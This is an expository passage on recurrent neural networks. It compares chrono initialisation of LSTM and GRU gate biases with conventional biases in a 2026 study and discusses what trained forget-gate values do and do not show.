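Kholodniak and Prokhorov ran a much larger comparison in *Gate Initialisation versus Recurrent Dropout and Zoneout in Learning Long Dependencies* (October 2026). They trained LSTMs and GRUs with 64 units on two tasks. In one, the network reads a long series of numbers and has to add the two that are marked. In the other, it sees one of eight symbols at the first step, then blanks, and has to name the symbol at the end. Half of the 720 runs used chrono initialisation, and the other half started the LSTM's forget bias at 1 and all other gate biases at 0. Most runs also used random noise, such as dropout, in the recurrent steps.

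| Experiment | Conventional biases | Chrono initialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 120 of 360 runs learned | 360 of 360 |
| Repeat in PyTorch, without added noise | 27 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| T_max about four times too small or too large | not applicable | 119 of 120 |

The difference is large and evidently not specific to one program. However, Kholodniak and Prokhorov deliberately chose lengths that are hard for conventional biases, and they counted a run as learning only if it reached the target within 5,000 updates. When they allowed 160 of the conventional runs up to 20,000 updates, the number that reached the target rose from 25 to 121. Many of the failed runs were therefore learning slowly. We would expect this from the table of learning signals, since a weak signal can still produce learning.

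The third row seems to conflict with the finding by Gu and colleagues that chrono initialisation is sensitive to T_max. But each of the 2026 tasks depends on a single long gap, which any sufficiently slow units can handle. Text has useful dependencies at many distances, most of them short, so a layer of slow units suits it less well.

Kholodniak and Prokhorov also measured how far input signals reached early in training. After 100 updates on the addition task, the output of the conventional LSTMs without added noise changed by about 0.000006 per unit of change in the first marked number. With chrono initialisation, it changed by about 0.005, nearly a thousand times as much.

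How quickly this sensitivity fades is an important part of why some networks learn and others don't, but some other difference between GRUs and LSTMs must matter too. On the addition task with 200 and 400 steps, the sensitivity faded about twice as fast per step in the conventional GRUs as in the conventional LSTMs, yet the GRUs learned the task within 5,000 updates and the LSTMs did not.

### Kept by design or by learning

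After those 100 updates, the LSTMs with chrono initialisation were as sensitive to the unmarked numbers as to the marked ones. Their starting biases let them retain information about early inputs, but they had not yet learned which inputs to retain.

Gate values in a trained network can therefore reflect how the designer initialised them more than what the network learned. Gu and colleagues compared forget values before and after training on their digit-copying task. The gates with chrono initialisation started at extreme values and barely changed, and the network solved the task. A forget gate near 1 after training is weak evidence that the network learned to keep information in that unit. To tell whether the value was learned, a researcher needs the values from before training, or evidence that the gate responds differently to different inputs, as the number units' gates do in the English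 language model.

The equations guarantee that gates can do what the functional account describes, but whether a network learns to use them that way depends on the gaps in its training data, its starting biases and how long it trains. On the addition task with 200 and 400 steps, none of the ten conventional LSTMs without added noise learned within 5,000 updates, while all ten with chrono initialisation did. Kholodniak and Prokhorov gave both groups the same six equations, the same training data and the same starting weights apart from the gate biases, so what the gates can do can't explain why only one group learned.
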